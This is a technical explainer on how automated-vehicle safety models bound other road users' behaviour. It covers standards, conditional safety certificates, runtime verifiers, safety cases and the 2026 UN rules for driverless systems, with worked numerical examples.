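IEEE 2846, from the engineering association IEEE, deals with assumptions about other road users. It applies to *safety-related models*, which include motion planners and onboard checkers, and lists the quantities that such a model has to bound in each of several scenarios. IEEE (2022) presented seven scenarios in an overview of the nearly final draft:

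| Scenario for the ego vehicle | Examples of what the model has to bound |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | hardest braking of the one ahead |
| Driving beside another road user | their sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time |
| Driving between two others | acceleration, least braking and response time of the one behind |
| Meeting a pedestrian or cyclist who is crossing | their speed, rate of turning and response time |
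| Crossing the path of oncoming traffic, for instance to overtake | acceleration, least braking and sideways weaving |
| Junction with everyone in view | hardest and least braking, rate of turning, response time |
| Junction with hidden road users | hardest braking, rate of turning, forward and sideways acceleration |

The working group derived the list by asking which movements by each type of road user in each scenario could bring that user closer to the ego vehicle.

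Parts of the list go beyond the proofs described earlier. Pek and Althoff consider the car behind only when the ego vehicle changes lanes, whereas the standard calls for bounds on that car's behaviour. The crossing scenario includes people who cross against a red light, whom the default rules of Koschi and Althoff exclude. A developer who uses their methods would have to show that the safety model also accounts for these cases.

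The standard sets no value for how hard the car ahead can brake. Its scenarios have to suit different speeds, operational design domains and regional driving habits. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Jack Weast, the Intel engineer who chaired the working group, describes it as a baseline that governments can adapt to local conditions. Like the designers of RSS, he rejects perfect safety as a goal. About 30 organisations, each with one vote, adopted the standard. They probably also found it easier to agree on a list of quantities than on numbers that might later be used to assign blame for a crash.

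The assumptions must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Cars sometimes brake at 8 m/s² on dry roads, so a developer could hardly defend assuming a limit of 2 m/s². But the definition does not specify how rare an event must be before the developer may ignore it.

Regulators had set very few such numbers by 2022. IEEE's overview found two precedents. German rules let an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

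IEEE 2846-2022 is still the current edition. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which adds scenarios and road users. The IEEE ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announced its formal publication for the summer, but IEEE's catalogue still lists it as an approved draft. In its description of the working group's projects, IEEE says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It also puts errors in perception and prediction outside the scope of both documents, so a vehicle that fails to detect cyclists could comply.

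### Taking the values from recorded traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to set numerical bounds using almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen with a speed limit of 50 km/h. They took the most extreme recorded value of each quantity as its bound. In 328 cases where a car followed another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s².

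Using this value as the limit would be dangerous. With the other parameters from the opening RSS example, and the correction by Koopman and colleagues for a follower with better brakes, a car at 50 km/h would need a gap of 9 m, compared with 39 m for a limit of 8 m/s². If the car keeps a 9 m gap and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it can hit the leader at a closing speed of 44 km/h.

Lower bounds are just as hard to infer from a recording. The lowest sideways braking that Certad and colleagues found for vehicles was 0.0001 m/s². At that rate, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s would move another 1,250 m sideways before it stopped drifting. Drivers mostly brake as hard as the situation requires, so recordings of ordinary traffic don't show the most or the least they would brake in an emergency.

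Published measurements can at least show that a limit is too low. The literature review that accompanies IEEE 2846 includes a pedestrian crossing a junction illegally at 4.6 m/s, more than twice Koschi and Althoff's default limit. In April 2025, IEEE published IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to choosing values, updating them as a traffic scene develops, and validating them against the resulting model's performance.

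### Contracts between components

IEEE 2846 covers what a vehicle assumes about other people. Its components also make assumptions about one another, and engineers can write these down as *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract (*A*, *G*) means that if the component's surroundings satisfy the assumption *A*, the component delivers the guarantee *G*. Two components fit together if the guarantee of the first implies the assumption of the second:

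*G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂.

A sensor system that guarantees to detect every car within 50 m is compatible with a planner that assumes detection within 40 m, but not with one that assumes 60 m.

Engineers can check a fixed contract once, before release, but sensor range changes with rain and dirt, so a contract written for the worst weather would make the vehicle needlessly cautious on most days. *Conditional safety certificates*, which Schneider and Trapp developed for systems that change while in use, leave part of the check to the running vehicle. A certificate contains several guarantees, ordered from best to worst, each with its own condition.

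Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, explain how it works. Before release, safety experts or an independent body examine the argument that each guarantee holds if its condition does. The condition is a Boolean function of two kinds of input:

- *Demands* are guarantees that the component needs from other components.
- *Runtime evidence* is anything that the system can test for itself with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the temperature is above freezing.

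During operation, evaluation starts with the components that don't depend on any others. Each component tests its evidence and passes its guarantees to the components that depend on it, until the system can determine which guarantee it can give for the whole function.

In one example, a tractor lets a baling machine control its speed and steering. The best guarantee allows full automation, a middle one allows it only in certain areas, and the lowest, which the system can always give, permits very limited operation. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amorim, Ratasich and colleagues, 2018) applies certificates with such guarantees to a case from the car industry.

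### A lane change that depends on rear sensing

The lane change from the first section shows how a certificate could work in a planner. The ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s, and cars in the left lane may approach at up to 25 m/s. The worst case is a car just beyond the range of the rear sensors. Suppose the ego vehicle crosses the lane marking 2 s after its decision, and the other driver starts to react only then. As before, that driver brakes at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 1 s.

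Rear sensing must then reach far enough to cover these distances:

- 20 m that the other car gains during the two seconds
- 22.5 m that it needs to slow to 15 m/s
- 4 m for delay in the certificate itself

The delay arises because the monitor should not react to every brief change in a sensor's readings. *Overture*, a guide to the certificates by the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes monitors that take a majority vote over recent samples. If the vote covers three samples, at five samples a second, the monitor can take 0.4 s to detect a loss of range. Cars detected earlier remain in the environment model, and a car that was out of range can come at most 4 m closer in that time.

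The lane-change component therefore demands a rear range of at least 46.5 m. According to the guide, a guarantee satisfies such a demand if it covers the whole demanded range. Suppose rear sensing guarantees 80 m when its lens is clean and the rain is light, 30 m when the lens is clean but the rain is heavy, and nothing when the lens is dirty. The vehicle then behaves as follows:

| Rear range guaranteed | Assumed top speed of cars behind | Range needed | Lane change |
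|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 25 m/s | 46.5 m | permitted |
| 30 m | 25 m/s | 46.5 m | blocked |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 20.1 m | permitted |
| none | any | – | blocked |

In an arbitration graph, this test belongs in the invocation condition. A lost guarantee should not automatically end the manoeuvre, because if the range drops when the vehicle is already halfway across, steering back may be more dangerous than finishing. The vehicle still has the fail-safe trajectory that the verifier accepted earlier. The verifier can also use the guaranteed range, which marks where it has to start placing phantom vehicles.

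A yes-or-no certificate does not show how reliable the sensing is. A radar that misses one car in 10,000 within 80 m may give the same guarantee as one that misses one in a million. Somebody has to decide before release which miss rate is low enough, and the certificate will not show during the drive that the radar has missed a motorcyclist.

### When the checker carries the safety requirement

ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A developer may divide a requirement between two elements if they are sufficiently independent and each can fulfil it alone. A developer can therefore assign the full grade D requirement to a checker, while the component it supervises needs only ordinary quality management. This is the standard's formal version of the shift in responsibility that Spieker and colleagues propose.

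A runtime verifier can relieve a behaviour component of the strict safety requirement only if the verifier catches every dangerous command without the component's help and is isolated from the component's faults, as in a Simplex system. The fallback needs the same safety grade as the verifier, since a rejection is useless without a safe alternative. Everything the verifier relies on also needs that grade, including the environment model. If the planner and verifier share an environment model, the strict requirement therefore still applies to perception, though no longer to the planner.

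The component may still need an availability requirement, because frequent stops in a live lane are a hazard even if the verifier works correctly each time.

ISO 21448, rather than ISO 26262, covers a verifier that works exactly as specified but with a wrong assumption. It concerns the *safety of the intended functionality*, which *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or performance. Assuming that other drivers brake at 6 m/s² when many brake at only 4 m/s² is a gap in the specification, while missing a cyclist in low sun is a gap in performance. Developers have to evaluate the risk of known dangerous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, which requires data from real traffic.

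ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems. It replaced the technical report ISO/TR 4804, which IEEE's overview cites in an example of a trajectory monitor. The monitor, which resembles the verifier in an arbitration graph, checks that the planned trajectory takes the stated assumptions into account.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. If a rule-based verifier checks the trajectories proposed by a learned planner, the developer can present the verifier as a safeguard against the planner's errors. If the verifier itself contains a learned model, as Waymo's "AI-based" layer does, the developer also needs evidence about that model's training data and errors. Using a learned model also makes for a much weaker argument that the verifier is simpler and easier to inspect than the planner.

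### Safety cases and performance indicators

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its latest edition, the third, added lorries in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk.

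For a verifier, part of the safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the vehicle does not run into the car ahead.
- Argument: the verifier rejects every trajectory that violates the safe following distance.
- Evidence: a proof of the formula, tests of the software, and braking measurements.
- Assumption: cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² less than once in 10,000 hours of following.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means in it. UL 4600 limits this freedom with long lists of hazards and unusual conditions to consider. But a developer who chose a convenient braking limit can also write the argument that the limit is adequate.

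*Safety performance indicators* test such an argument against what happens on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires developers to keep validating the safety case using these indicators and fleet data, and to take countermeasures when they detect violations. An indicator for the assumption above would count how often a car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s².

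A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each spend ten hours a day following other cars collects 10,000 hours of data daily. If the assumed rate is right, the fleet records at most one such event a day on average, and the chance of five or more in a day is below 0.4%. Five events in a day would therefore be strong evidence against the assumption, even if every vehicle had enough room to avoid a collision. The developer would then have to revise the safety case, for instance by raising the limit to 10 m/s² and accepting longer gaps.

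Measurement errors can produce false breaches. If a vehicle measures another car's speed twice, 0.2 s apart, and the readings are wrong by 0.25 m/s in opposite directions, braking at 6 m/s² can look like braking at 8.5 m/s². Koschi and Althoff had the same problem on their test drives. A developer can smooth the data, but heavy smoothing also hides short, hard braking.

The indicators can also be incomplete. A company may track braking closely but have no indicator for people who cross against the lights. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* therefore proposes further indicators that measure how well the chosen ones protect the safety case. In *ACCESS* (2024), software automatically re-evaluates parts of a safety case during operation. It reports whether the case is still valid but must not take control, so another part of the system has to respond.

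### What the UN rules and national law require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation, numbered 185 in documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

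Manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists what the draft from January requires for this:

- a safety management system, which an authority can audit
- a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence
- proof that simulations and other tests are credible
- reports of critical and significant occurrences once vehicles are in service
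- onboard recording of safety-relevant data

The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft does not prescribe a single performance threshold. The rules therefore seem to leave manufacturers free to decide whether to use a runtime verifier and which braking limits to set in it. If authorities interpret "significant occurrence" to cover only collisions and near misses, a manufacturer's braking assumption could fail five times a day without the manufacturer having to report it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts were still drafting guidance in May 2026 on topics including in-service monitoring and the safety case.

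The UN Regulation could not take effect before the last days of 2026, because countries have six months to object after they receive notice of it. The Global Technical Regulation applies only in countries that write it into their own law.

In late 2026, a manufacturer's obligations therefore still depended on national rules. Germany has had a law on driverless operation in approved areas since 2021, and the EU has had approval rules for automated driving systems since 2022. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but much of it depends on later regulations. In the United States, NHTSA relies largely on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and states such as California decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

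All these documents set out what developers must state, argue or report. They provide no evidence that a vehicle with a complete safety case has fewer crashes than one without. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the UN rules as the start of a developing framework but does not regard them as validation of the technology.

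### Monitors have assumptions too

A vehicle can test some assumptions while it drives. Other assumptions concern events so rare that only a fleet can measure them. Measurement cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

| Assumption | Where to check it | Possible check | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip of the road | on board | compare commanded with measured braking | the road ahead is like the road just driven |
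| Sensor range | on board | note how far away signposts on the map first appear | a cyclist is as easy to detect as a signpost |
| How hard others brake | fleet | count breaches per hour of following | speed measurements are accurate and traffic habits stay the same |
| How often perception misses someone | fleet | review samples with people or a better detector | the reviewers notice what the vehicle missed |
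| Acceptable risk | nowhere | a decision by developers, regulators or courts | – |

Even the onboard checks are partly indirect. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² without slipping shows that the road allows at least 2 m/s², but not that it allows 8 m/s². With the usual delay of 0.4 s, a verifier that relied only on the lower value would calculate a stopping distance of 62 m from 15 m/s, compared with 20 m at 8 m/s². To use a higher value, the car must brake harder from time to time or estimate the grip from slight wheel slip using a tyre model.

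Each monitor replaces one assumption with another. In Schneider and colleagues' tractor example, the system uses satellite positioning and a map to decide which safety level applies. They concede that this mechanism "needs to be safe in its own right" and then assume that it is. A second monitor could check the positioning, but it would rely on assumptions of its own.

The extra monitor is still worthwhile if the assumption it relies on is less likely to fail than the one it checks, or fails for different reasons. Checking sensor range against signposts will reveal fog, even though it provides little evidence of how well the sensor detects cyclists in dark clothing. Developers can also treat missing evidence as a failure, so that the system uses the 30 m guarantee instead of the 80 m one when the rain sensor fails.

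Every guarantee in a conditional certificate depends on evidence except the lowest, which needs none. This works for a tractor, which can usually stand still in a field without harming anyone. A car on a motorway has no such guarantee, because even an emergency stop is safe only if the drivers behind brake in time.

Measurement can provide at most a rate. Fleet data might show that cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² once in 10,000 hours, and engineers can estimate how many of those events would end in a collision at a given following distance. Whether the vehicle may keep that distance depends on how much risk its passengers and other road users should have to bear. IEEE 2846 leaves this decision to developers and governments, and UL 4600 leaves it to the author of the safety case. Under the UN Regulation, an approval authority has to judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable.
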